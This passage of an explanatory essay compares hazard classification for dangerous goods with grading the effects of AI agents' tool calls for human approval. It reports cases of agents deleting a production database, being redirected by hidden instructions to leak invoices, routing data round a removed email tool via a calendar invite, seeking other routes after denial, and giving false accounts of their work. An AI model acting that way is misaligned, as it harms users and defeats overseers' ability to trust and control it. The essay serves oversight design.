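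Yang tested the program on 300 invented actions, 50 in each of six categories such as file operations and network access. With the language model switched off, the program gave the right verdict for 95.0% of them and the right risk level for 73.7%. This headline result therefore doesn't measure how accurately the model rates the five dimensions. The runs with the model couldn't measure that either, because the test actions have labels only for the verdict and the overall risk.

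Switching the model on made the program safer and less accurate. For this test Yang used DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and took the more severe of the two verdicts. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| | Rules only | Rules and language model |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 285 of 300 | 264 of 300 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 7 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Safe actions not simply allowed | 3 of 133 | 12 of 133 |

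Yang attributes the lower accuracy to the extra false alarms on safe actions. But nine more false alarms and six fewer misses account for only three of the program's 21 additional errors. The rest probably came from the 38 actions that deserved a warning, which the model may often have marked for blocking instead. Someone guarding a live database might accept more errors overall in exchange for fewer misses, though the evidence for that benefit is a difference of only six actions.

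About half of the wrong risk levels confused "high" with "critical", a distinction Yang considers subjective even for people. Other errors occurred because the command didn't contain the information needed to judge its risk. The rules allowed a misspelt package to be installed because they had no list of genuine names to compare it with. They also allowed an upload whose danger depended on which file was being sent.

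Yang wrote the rules and chose all the labels for the 300 actions, so the test partly measures whether the program matches Yang's own judgment. Yang wrote a second set of 630 actions after freezing the rules, but then added rules for some of the actions the program had missed and kept those actions in the test. The paper gives the resulting accuracy as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another, and Yang does not present either figure as performance on unseen commands.

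### Dividing the work

A consignor knows both what is in the drum and where it is going. For a tool call, different parties hold that knowledge:

| Who labels | What they can see | What they can't see | Pressure on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The code | The arguments of a particular call | A safe-looking tool gets fewer prompts |
| The client | The arguments and the session so far | Usually the code | Users complain about prompts |
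| An independent reviewer | The code, if it is public | The arguments, and any later change to the code | Thousands of tools to review |

A program like AgentTrust works from the information available to the client, even if another company writes it. It would probably approve the PDF converter, because the upload happens inside the tool. Shi and colleagues' checker caught that case but couldn't determine whether a particular PDF was confidential.

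It therefore makes sense for the supplier to declare what the tool can do and for the client to grade each call. The client should be able to raise a grade on suspicion, as a carrier may stop a lorry, but should lower one only on evidence, such as a check that a repository is private. That evidence could include a trusted supplier's word, but should not include an unknown supplier's claim that its tool is "read-only".

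Independent reviewers can't read every tool, just as the American regulator couldn't approve 30,000 chemicals in advance, but they could concentrate on the suppliers most likely to be wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, so a registry that finds three faulty tools on one server has good reason to read the server's other tools. The exceptions for explosives and carcinogens suggest requiring outside review for a short list of tools, such as those that can move money or run any command.

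The record of each call should show where every grade came from. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that software relying on other people's tools must separate properties that somebody has established from those that are assumed or unknown. The entry for a deletion might then read "destruction II (client found last night's backup); disclosure none (supplier's statement, unchecked)". With the date and the tool's version added, this entry would serve as a proof of classification. It would also show the approver that the disclosure grade is less certain because nobody has checked it.

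## Correcting a classification that proves wrong

A consignor who keeps perfect records can still ship a substance under the wrong hazard, because the official list may be wrong. If a substance has a named entry, the consignor must use the classification printed there. Suppose the list puts a solvent in Class 3 alone, but the maker's own tests later show that it is also toxic through the skin. Drums labelled according to the list will carry no warning of the toxicity, but if the consignor adds a toxic label, a carrier may refuse them. The United States reported this problem in 2000 for packages with labels that the regulations did not provide for.

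### Adding a hazard that the list leaves out

The European Chemical Industry Council (Cefic), a trade association, raised such inconsistencies with the UN sub-committee in 2014. A working group drafted an answer during a coffee break, and Belgium and the United States submitted it that September in the United Nations' *Proposed amendments to the Model Regulations and Guiding Principles* (2014). It applied to a consignor whose test data show a class or division that the named entry omits. With the competent authority's approval, the consignor could do one of two things:

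- keep the UN number and name, and add the missing hazard to the labels, placards and papers;
- move to the generic or n.o.s. entry that best reflects all the hazards.

The first option is available only if the primary class stays the same and the new combination of hazards would not change the other conditions, such as the packing and tank rules.

ADR has had this rule since its 2017 edition, in paragraph 2.1.2.8. The precedence table largely determines which option a consignor can use. Take three flammable liquids that turn out to be toxic through the skin as well:

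| Listed as | Tests also show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class 3, group II | 6.1, group III | Class 3 stays primary. The consignor can keep the entry and add a toxic label if the other conditions match. |
| Class 3, group II | 6.1, group I | Class 3 stays primary, but the packing group rises to I. The consignor has to move to UN 1992, "flammable liquid, toxic, n.o.s." |
| Class 3, group III | 6.1, group II | Toxicity becomes primary. The consignor has to move to UN 2929, "toxic liquid, flammable, organic, n.o.s." |

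The approval is meant to be temporary. The authority that grants it should inform the UN sub-committee and propose a change to the list, so that the correction applies to every shipper. If the sub-committee rejects the change, the authority should withdraw its approval.

The rule's weak point is that a consignor who discovers a missing hazard "may" apply for approval but can also keep following the list. A company that tests its product and reports the hazard has to fill in an application and explain a new warning to its customers, while a competitor that never ran the test carries on as before.

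The rule also covers only missing classes. It does not help when the list gives the right class but too mild a packing group, or when the list gives a hazard that a particular product lacks. Canada exempts some such products by not counting a listed substance as dangerous goods if its form, state or concentration meets none of the criteria for any class. The regulator, Transport Canada, had planned to drop this exception but kept it after two objections, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act* (2026).

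### Tetramethylammonium hydroxide

Tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH) is a strong alkali that chip factories use in weak solution to develop the light-sensitive coating on silicon. For years the UN list placed TMAH solutions in Class 8 as UN 1835, in packing groups II and III, without listing toxicity as a hazard.

Workers have died after tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH) splashed on their skin. It burns, but the main danger is that some of it passes through the skin into the blood and acts on the nerves, which can stop the victim's breathing. The labelling exception for corrosives that only destroy tissue therefore could not cover TMAH.

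The Netherlands brought the case to the sub-committee in late 2021. The United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2021) records general agreement that the classification should change, preferably based on human data and otherwise on animal data. The disagreement was about concentrations. In 2022 the Netherlands submitted papers, and two industry bodies, Cefic and the Dangerous Goods Advisory Council, submitted their own. Belgium led an informal session to reconcile them, but it ended without consensus, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2022). The industry bodies then wrote a text that reflected the majority view.

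According to an industry association's daily summary of the meeting, published by IHMM (2022), the Netherlands accepted the limits for packing groups I and II because they now rested on human experience. It objected that the limit for group III, which still rested on animal tests, did not follow the principles of classification. Spain also opposed the text, but the United States, Canada and Belgium supported it, and the sub-committee adopted it by a majority in December 2022.

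| | Old classification | New classification |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in water, 25% or more | 8, group II or III | 6.1 (8), group I |
| Solution in water, above 2.5% and below 25% | 8, group II or III | 8 (6.1), group II |
| Solution in water, 2.5% or less | 8, group II or III | 8, group III |
| Solid | 8, group II | 6.1 (8), group I |

These results fit the precedence table, which puts corrosion first in the middle range because both hazards are in group II there.

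The Dutch objection concerns the 2.5% TMAH limit that decides whether a drum carries any toxic label. The usual developer in chip factories contains about 2.38%, just below the limit, so it has no such label. If animals tolerate the chemical on their skin better than people do, the limit is too lenient.

The change affected packaging as well as labels. Shippers could previously send the solid in inner packages of up to 1 kg under the relaxed rules for small quantities. The amendments listed by the United Nations removed that allowance and required stronger portable tanks. They also let shippers use the old entries until 31 December 2026, five years after the first Dutch paper.

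### A word that nobody defined

The new entries cover only TMAH in water with no more than 1% of other ingredients. Shippers have to classify most other mixtures by the general criteria, but the sub-committee set fixed limits for those with more than 1% of a surfactant, a detergent-like substance that helps a liquid spread. For these mixtures, the limit for packing group I drops from 25% TMAH to 8.75%.

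A 10% solution in plain water is therefore 8 (6.1) in group II. If the maker adds 2% of a surfactant, the mixture becomes UN 2927, "toxic liquid, corrosive, organic, n.o.s.", in group I, probably because a surfactant helps the poison get through the skin.

Ingredients other than surfactants can also speed absorption through the skin. In June 2025 Merck KGaA's American electronics business asked PHMSA whether "surfactant" included anything that might do so. PHMSA replied in January 2026 that the American rules do not define the word (DerKinderen, 2026). It generally means a substance that lowers a liquid's surface tension because one part of it attracts water and another repels it. If a mixture contains something else that speeds absorption, the shipper must classify the mixture from the general criteria.

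One shipper can therefore classify a mixture by a fixed limit, while another with an equally poisonous mixture may have to find evidence. The sub-committee based its rule on a type of ingredient, although the danger comes from absorption. Designers of agent software could easily do the same. A rule that treats every tool with "email" in its name as a possible disclosure would miss a web search containing a customer's name.

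### Ethylene oxide, and a change in Canada

Ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, needed a smaller correction. The list classified it as toxic and flammable, and in 2022 Germany proposed adding corrosion as another subsidiary hazard. This would not affect the primary class, because gases outrank corrosives in the fixed order. Some experts at the December 2022 session still wanted more detailed data on the risks and implications, and Germany agreed to revise its proposal.

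The UN committee adopted the change on 6 December 2024. ICAO's *Draft Amendments to Part 3 of the Technical Instructions* (2025) adds it to the air rules for 2027–2028, for ethylene oxide and two mixtures with carbon dioxide. The pure gas is already banned from passenger and cargo aircraft, so the extra label matters more on roads and ships. BAM's *Ethylene oxide, liquefied under pressure* still lists flammability as the only subsidiary hazard under the current sea amendment.

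Germany also asked for new entries for chlorophenols, a family of chemicals that the list treated as toxic. Some experts doubted that the entries were needed without evidence of a safety problem. The same ICAO draft still includes two new entries for corrosive solid chlorophenols, one of which covers those that are also toxic.

In June 2026, Canada deleted an exemption from its precedence rule. The line that makes explosives the primary class had exempted eight entries for "Type B" organic peroxides and self-reactive substances, which have explosive properties but belong primarily to other classes. The line now reads "Class 1, Explosives".

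The Canadian amendments were generally meant to bring the rules closer to international ones. Canada Gazette adds that Transport Canada redrafted some provisions to make them coherent and avoid overlap, which may explain why it deleted the exemption. Each of the eight substances has its own line in the Canadian list, with Class 1 as a subsidiary hazard, so the exemption was probably redundant and deleting it should not change any labels.

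The amendments also extended the ranking to articles, such as a machine that contains both a flammable gas and an acid. The consignor finds the primary class of each substance inside, ranks those classes in the usual way, and puts Class 9 last.

In November 2022, Transport Canada proposed adopting the UN's classification scheme automatically, including later changes (Canada Gazette, 2022). It dropped this part of the proposal after critics pointed out that the UN might adopt something that conflicted with Canadian policy. The amendments instead align Canada with the twenty-second UN edition, which predates the TMAH correction in the twenty-third. Transport Canada also kept a provision it had planned to repeal, which covers substances whose classification is based on human experience and not on standard tests alone.

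### What set the pace

| Correction | Raised | Adopted | In force | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAH | Late 2021 | December 2022 | From 2025, with the old entries allowed until the end of 2026 | Deaths of workers, with animal tests for the weakest solutions |
| Ethylene oxide | By late 2022 | December 2024 | From January 2027 by air | Its corrosive properties |
| Canada's precedence rule | November 2022, as part of a wider package | June 2026 | June 2026, with a year's transition | Alignment and clearer drafting |

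TMAH needed the largest change, yet the sub-committee agreed to it in about a year, while the extra hazard for ethylene oxide took at least two. The deaths from TMAH made the change hard to oppose. The timing also helped, because the UN committee adopts its amendments every second December. The Dutch paper arrived a year before that deadline, whereas Germany's was still under discussion at the last session of the cycle.

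After adoption, both corrections waited another two years for the next editions of the transport rules. The delay is mainly to give companies time to reprint labels and replace packaging, not to gather more evidence, and in the meantime people handle drums with labels that the experts already know are incomplete. For methyl isocyanate, sixteen years passed between the first official criticism of its classification system and the 1985 rule.

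### Proposals for new tool annotations

The Model Context Protocol has a more basic problem than a wrong entry, since its four hints leave out whole kinds of harm. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol listed five open proposals:

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Draft |
| Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX | Draft |
| unsafeOutputHint | Proposal |
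| secretHint | Proposal |
| trustedHint | Proposal |

GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote the first proposal after finding gaps while running the protocol in their own products. Judging by their titles, the proposals mostly concern disclosure and untrusted content, and none is obviously about placing orders or changing permissions.

The April charter of the Model Context Protocol discussion group mentions six proposals and lists four, all drafts. Two of these are in the table. The third would set model preferences for tools, and the fourth would add preflight checks, which run before a call does and so could take its arguments into account. The group can only make recommendations, and the protocol does not appear to have adopted any of these proposals since.

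The maintainers suggest five questions for judging a new annotation. Here they are applied to an invented hint that a tool can place orders:

| Question | Answer for the invented hint |
|---|---|
| What would a client do differently? | Show the price and ask the user before the call |
| Is it useful if the client doesn't trust the supplier? | A "yes" is, because it makes the client more careful, but a "no" isn't |
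| Could a custom field do the job? | Within one company, yes, but other companies' clients would not read it |
| Does it help with combinations of tools? | Yes, because the client could add up the orders in a session |
| Is it a hint or a contract? | A hint, since a firm spending limit belongs in the payment system |

The first question has already caused trouble for an early draft of the governance annotations. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, told the draft's supporters that it was unclear how a client would behave differently.

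These are sensible questions about whether a label would be useful, but none is about whether anyone has been harmed for lack of it. The maintainers come closest when they advise people to try an idea in a custom field first and return with evidence from real use. The UN sub-committee gives harm more weight. At the December 2022 session, for example, most of the experts who spoke saw no need to amend the rule for polyester resin kits because nobody had shown a safety concern. That standard can be too strict, since it may mean waiting for an accident. But if the maintainers never ask about harm, the protocol could gain hints for imaginary problems while common ones go unmarked.

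### What incident reports would have to contain

The deaths from TMAH could support new limits only because people knew roughly how strong the solutions were. Without the concentrations, the sub-committee would have known that the chemical was dangerous but not where to draw the lines. A report that "an agent deleted a database" has the same defect. To correct a tool's label, a reviewer would need:

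- the tool, its version and the arguments of the call, with private details removed;
- the grades that the approver saw, and who assigned them;
- what the call actually did, and whether anyone could reverse it;
- the condition that made this call harmful when similar calls were not.

The published accounts of the PocketOS deletion name the command and explain why it did so much damage. That is enough to write a better entry for volumeDelete, such as "destruction I unless a separate backup exists". A single accident can justify a correction when its cause is this clear.

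A count of bad deletions alone cannot show how common the problem is. Five bad deletions in a hundred calls would justify a confirmation prompt every time, but five in ten million might not. Client software could count calls far more easily than a regulator can count drums of dangerous goods, but companies would have to be willing to share the totals.

Accident reports would also understate leaks. Canada requires airlines to report misdeclared dangerous goods that they find in cargo, even if the goods have hurt no one. To catch the missed leaks, an agent's operator could similarly check a sample of approved calls and report any whose effects did not match the label.

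A correction that takes five years would be useless for a tool whose code may change next week. A client can raise a grade the same day, and it needs no authority's approval because a stricter prompt in one company does not delay anyone else's work. The company should still report the case so that the supplier can correct the label for everyone. If new evidence justifies a lower grade, that grade should apply only to the version of the tool that somebody checked.

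No organisation appears to have the job of receiving such reports and changing the labels. The AI Incident Database collects accounts of accidents but does not classify tools. A tool registry would be a natural place to start, since it could attach a correction to the faulty version and send that correction to every client using that version.

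## Three agent actions classified from start to finish

Until a registry maintains such labels, a company that runs agents has to classify their calls itself. A one-page scheme can classify three very different calls: deleting a storage volume, emailing customer records to an accountant, and installing software from the web.

### A one-page scheme

This scheme is an illustration, which nobody has adopted or tried on real calls. It uses the five effect classes and their grading criteria, and has six rules:

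1. Administrator control for an outsider comes first and grade I disclosure second, because nobody can reliably contain either afterwards.
2. In any other pair, the effect with the higher grade comes first, so that the approver sees the worst damage first.
3. As an exception, grade I untrusted content ranks below a grade II effect of any other class, because it does harm only through a later call.
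4. Between equal grades, the order is disclosure, access change, outside commitment, destruction, untrusted content, because harm that involves other people is usually harder to put right. At grade I, destruction moves ahead of outside commitment, because even a trivial order can be impossible to cancel.
5. The overall grade is the highest grade of any effect, so a mild primary effect can't loosen the approval.
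6. The label gives the primary effect and then the others in brackets, each with its own grade. To stay short, it leaves out grade III effects unless the call has nothing worse.

These rules fill all 90 cells of the precedence table. Grade I disclosure settles 12 of them, the higher grade 48, the exception 4, and the order for equal grades 26. One cell has two answers, because grade I access change outranks grade I disclosure only if an outsider gains administrator control.

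A plain description of what is at risk follows the label. It could also include the amount, as shipping papers do. J. J. Keller gives the example "2 drums, UN1717, Acetyl chloride, 3, (8), II, 180 lb", which lists the quantity of the chemical as well as its hazards.

### Deleting a volume and its backups

The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026 is a good model for this call because both sides published accounts of it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, and Abdelwahab's account for Railway quote the same command, which identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

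On the evidence available that afternoon, the destruction was grade I. Crane explains that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. PocketOS could not restore the bookings made since then. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

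Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps off-site copies in case it loses a data centre. In hindsight, grade II fits better, but an approver has to grade a call on what they can find out beforehand, and Railway's staff described these deletions as permanent.

The call also has an outside commitment of grade II. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS could repair its commitments to these customers, but only with extra work.

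This stretches the class, which covers obligations that a call creates, such as an order. The deletion broke existing obligations, so a separate class for interrupted service might be cleaner. The effect is still worth listing, because restoring a database on Monday does not help someone who was waiting at a rental desk on Saturday.

The label is "destruction I (outside commitment II)", and the description might read "live bookings database and its backups; newest other copy is three months old".

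The same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have been destruction grade III, because the dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the same delay for the programming interface, so the command that the agent sent is now grade III too. The service would still stop until somebody noticed and restored the volume, so the label becomes "outside commitment II".

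*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which builds a seven-level severity scale for agents' actions, reports the same dependence. Adding text to a file was irreversible in the test environment because its drive kept no old versions, but it would be reversible on a drive that did. Each environment therefore needs its own list of reversible tools.

### Emailing customer records to an accountant

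A company asks its agent to send customer records to its outside accountant, with a message asking the accountant to start on the annual accounts. The accountant is a known outsider, so the disclosure is grade II. The company can cancel the work free of charge, so the outside commitment is grade III.

Disclosure is primary because it has the higher grade. The overall grade is II, and the label is "disclosure II", with a description such as "names, addresses and payments of 400 customers go to the company's accountant". The approver sees the request for work only after opening the full list.

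This is the most routine of the three calls, and the approver will usually be right to allow it. The description matters more than the grade here, because the approver may know that the accountant needs the payments but not the addresses. *ArguShield* (2026) tests agents on that kind of decision. Across 120 invented tasks, it sorts the values that an agent might put into a call into those the agent can release silently, those it should ask about, and those it should withhold. If the values were sorted this way, the approver could remove the addresses instead of allowing or refusing the whole email.

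### Running an installer from the web

Many programs come with a short script that the user downloads and runs as administrator. When an agent does this, whoever wrote the script controls the machine for as long as it runs, which is a grade I access change. The script's messages return to the agent as free text from a known company, so the untrusted content is grade II. If the script also replaces a settings file and keeps the old version beside it, that is grade III destruction.

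Administrator control for an outsider heads the fixed order, so the label is "access change I (untrusted content II)".

The destruction grade applies only if somebody has read the script. Otherwise the worst-case default would make it grade I, and the label would become "access change I (destruction I, untrusted content II)". The command alone shows little of what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt that didn't explain the command's effects contributed to the problem. For example, a command to run a setup file looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

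Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets a command run but holds back every change to the user's files until the user accepts it. The approver can then grade the changes the script made instead of guessing what they would be. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Holding back changes doesn't prevent disclosure, so the file system asks the user before a program reads sensitive files.

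The approver can also ask whether the installer needs administrator rights. Using them where ordinary rights would do is the largest of the five kinds of overreach in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a benchmark for agents' choice of tools. If the program can be installed for only one user, the grade for the access change and the overall grade both fall to II.

### Four summaries of the same calls

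The weighted sum in this table gives 9 points for grade I, 3 for grade II and 1 for grade III. To save space, the table omits the classes with no effect, which the full list includes.

| Summary | Deletion | Email | Installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | I | II | I |
| Weighted sum | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Primary effect with subsidiaries | Destruction I (outside commitment II) | Disclosure II | Access change I (untrusted content II) |
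| Full list | Destruction I, outside commitment II | Disclosure II, outside commitment III | Destruction III, access change I, untrusted content II |

An approver would learn and miss different things from each:

| Summary | What the approver learns | What the approver misses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | The deletion and the installer need strict approval | Whether to ask about backups or about the script's authors |
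| Weighted sum | The email is much milder than the other two | What any of the calls would do |
| Primary effect with subsidiaries | What to check first, and any other serious effect | The request for work and the replaced settings |
| Full list | Every effect, and which classes are empty | Which effect to check first |

The sum ranks the installer one point above the deletion only because of a settings file that the user can restore immediately. A total of 12 is also ambiguous, since 45 combinations of effects and grades produce it. One is a call with four grade II effects, none of them irreversible.

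In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) show how much small items can distort a sum. They scored the AI agents of an imaginary bank by multiplying each agent's possible impact by its autonomy and adding points for its tools. An agent that only indexed documents scored 32 because it had 60 read-only tools. By the same formula, an agent that values loan collateral scores 29. Narayanan and Nagaraj fixed this by capping the points for tools, after which the indexer scored 9.2 and the collateral agent 15.8.

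The highest grade has a different problem. Before giving it, someone has to decide how one kind of harm compares with another. Published scales differ on whether a permanent deletion is worse than an email to an outsider. Younesi ranks the deletion higher. Owiredu-Ashley's scale ranks the email higher if an attacker caused both and the deletion affects only the user. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark that plants misleading requests in agents' work, puts both in the middle of its three tiers. An approver who sees only "high" can't tell which of these judgments produced the grade.

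There is some evidence that fuller prompts lead to better decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used a situation much like the email to the accountant. A user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only, but hidden instructions make the agent copy the raw invoices into the attachment. The recipient and the file name both look right. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four kinds of prompt:

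| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

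Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The sentence about the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 volunteers per prompt, the adjusted difference could range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. None of the prompts had effect classes or grades, so the experiment is better evidence for the plain description that follows the label than for the label itself. Real approvers also see far fewer unsafe requests than the volunteers did and have more opportunity to become careless.

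### Checking 270 triples for cycles

A program should test all 270 combinations of three effects, as the rule about untrusted content shows, and it can do so in well under a second.

Suppose the designers had begun without that exception, so that the higher grade always came first. When they noticed that the hazard from a web page outranked the loss of a file, they put grade II destruction above grade I untrusted content. After a complaint about an order, they did the same for outside commitment, but they didn't think about disclosure or access change.

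An agent uploads customer records to an accountant's online service. The upload discloses data (disclosure II), starts paid work that the company can cancel for a fee (outside commitment II), and returns a page of public comments (untrusted content I). Disclosure outranks a commitment of equal grade. The commitment outranks the comments because of the new exception, and the comments outrank the disclosure because they have the higher grade. The label therefore depends on which two effects the program compares first.

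Correcting one pair at a time can make matters worse:

| Grade II effects ranked above grade I untrusted content | Cycles in 270 triples |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Destruction | 3 |
| Destruction and outside commitment | 4 |
| Destruction, outside commitment and access change | 3 |
| All four other classes | 0 |

Extending the exception to all four classes, as the scheme's third rule does, repairs the table. Nine triples contain both grade I access change and grade I disclosure. Each needs two tests because that pair has two possible answers, which brings the full check to 279 tests. The repaired table passes them all.

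A second check is also worth running. Raising an effect's grade should never make it lose to an effect that it used to outrank. The repaired table passes this check too, because it is equivalent to a single list:

| Position | Effects, from the highest |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Administrator control for an outsider; disclosure I |
| 3–5 | Other access change I; destruction I; outside commitment I |
| 6–9 | Disclosure II; access change II; outside commitment II; destruction II |
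| 10–11 | Untrusted content I; untrusted content II |
| 12–16 | Disclosure III; access change III; outside commitment III; destruction III; untrusted content III |

Designers could avoid cycles by writing the list directly. Comparing pairs is still useful because it is easier to judge whether an order matters more than a lost file than to decide whether a hazard belongs eighth or ninth in a list.

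### One changed argument

If the agent mistypes the accountant's address, the records would go to someone the company doesn't know. The disclosure then rises to grade I, although the tool, the attachment and the message are the same. If the agent instead uses the right address and attaches accounts the company has already published, there is no disclosure.

| Version of the email | Disclosure | Outside commitment | Label | Weighted sum |
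|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | II | III | Disclosure II | 4 |
| Unknown recipient | I | III | Disclosure I | 10 |
| Published accounts attached | None | III | Outside commitment III | 1 |

The mistyped address moves the call to second in the list, above the PocketOS deletion. The weighted sum still ranks the call below both the deletion and the installer. Younesi's tiers put any email to an outsider in R2, so the mistake would not change the tier.

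*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats sending data to the wrong recipient and sharing more than the task needs as separate failures. They also need separate checks. A program can catch a wrong address by comparing it with the company's contacts. Knowing what is in the attachment is harder, because an agent may have assembled the file from several others.

Hossain and colleagues recorded where each file came from. If an agent copies customer records into a new file, the new file stays linked to the records, whatever its name. Their monitor caught 107 of 120 test violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but 60% without the links between files.

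### Signs that a scheme is failing

When a reviewer checks a sample of past calls, one bad sign is a tool whose calls always have the same label, because the program is then probably grading calls by the tool's name. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed the email tool, and the benchmark's rate of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 runs, the agent still passed on the message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The reviewer should therefore also look for calls that reached an outside address without a disclosure grade.

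The reviewer should also look at what the agent did after each refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are built to look for another route when someone denies them permission. If the agent's next call had the same effect but received a milder label, the scheme has a gap.

People may use the ranking as a reason to leave out lower-ranked effects. A company with a flammable and corrosive product asked the Compliance Center, which trains shippers, whether the precedence table allowed it to leave off the corrosive label because the box was too small for both. The table doesn't allow this, because it only determines which class is primary, and both labels are still required. Software designers may make the same mistake when they are short of screen space.

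Grades based on the agent's own account of its work are unreliable. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

Agreement among graders is reassuring only if someone has checked the grades against the facts. Owiredu-Ashley had three AI models grade 188 runs, and the models agreed closely. But all three missed every case in which the agent had sent data out and then deleted the evidence. There were only three such cases, so a reviewer who looked only at the overall agreement would not have noticed the misses.

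A rising approval rate may reflect habit rather than trust. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reading prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Planted test calls like Anthropic's would show whether habit or trust is behind the rise.

Finally, the reviewer should keep a list of harms that fit none of the classes well. The broken bookings at PocketOS were put under outside commitment because no other class was a closer fit. If several more cases of interrupted service are put there, the scheme needs a sixth class, and the designers will have to fill in the new pairs and run the cycle check again.
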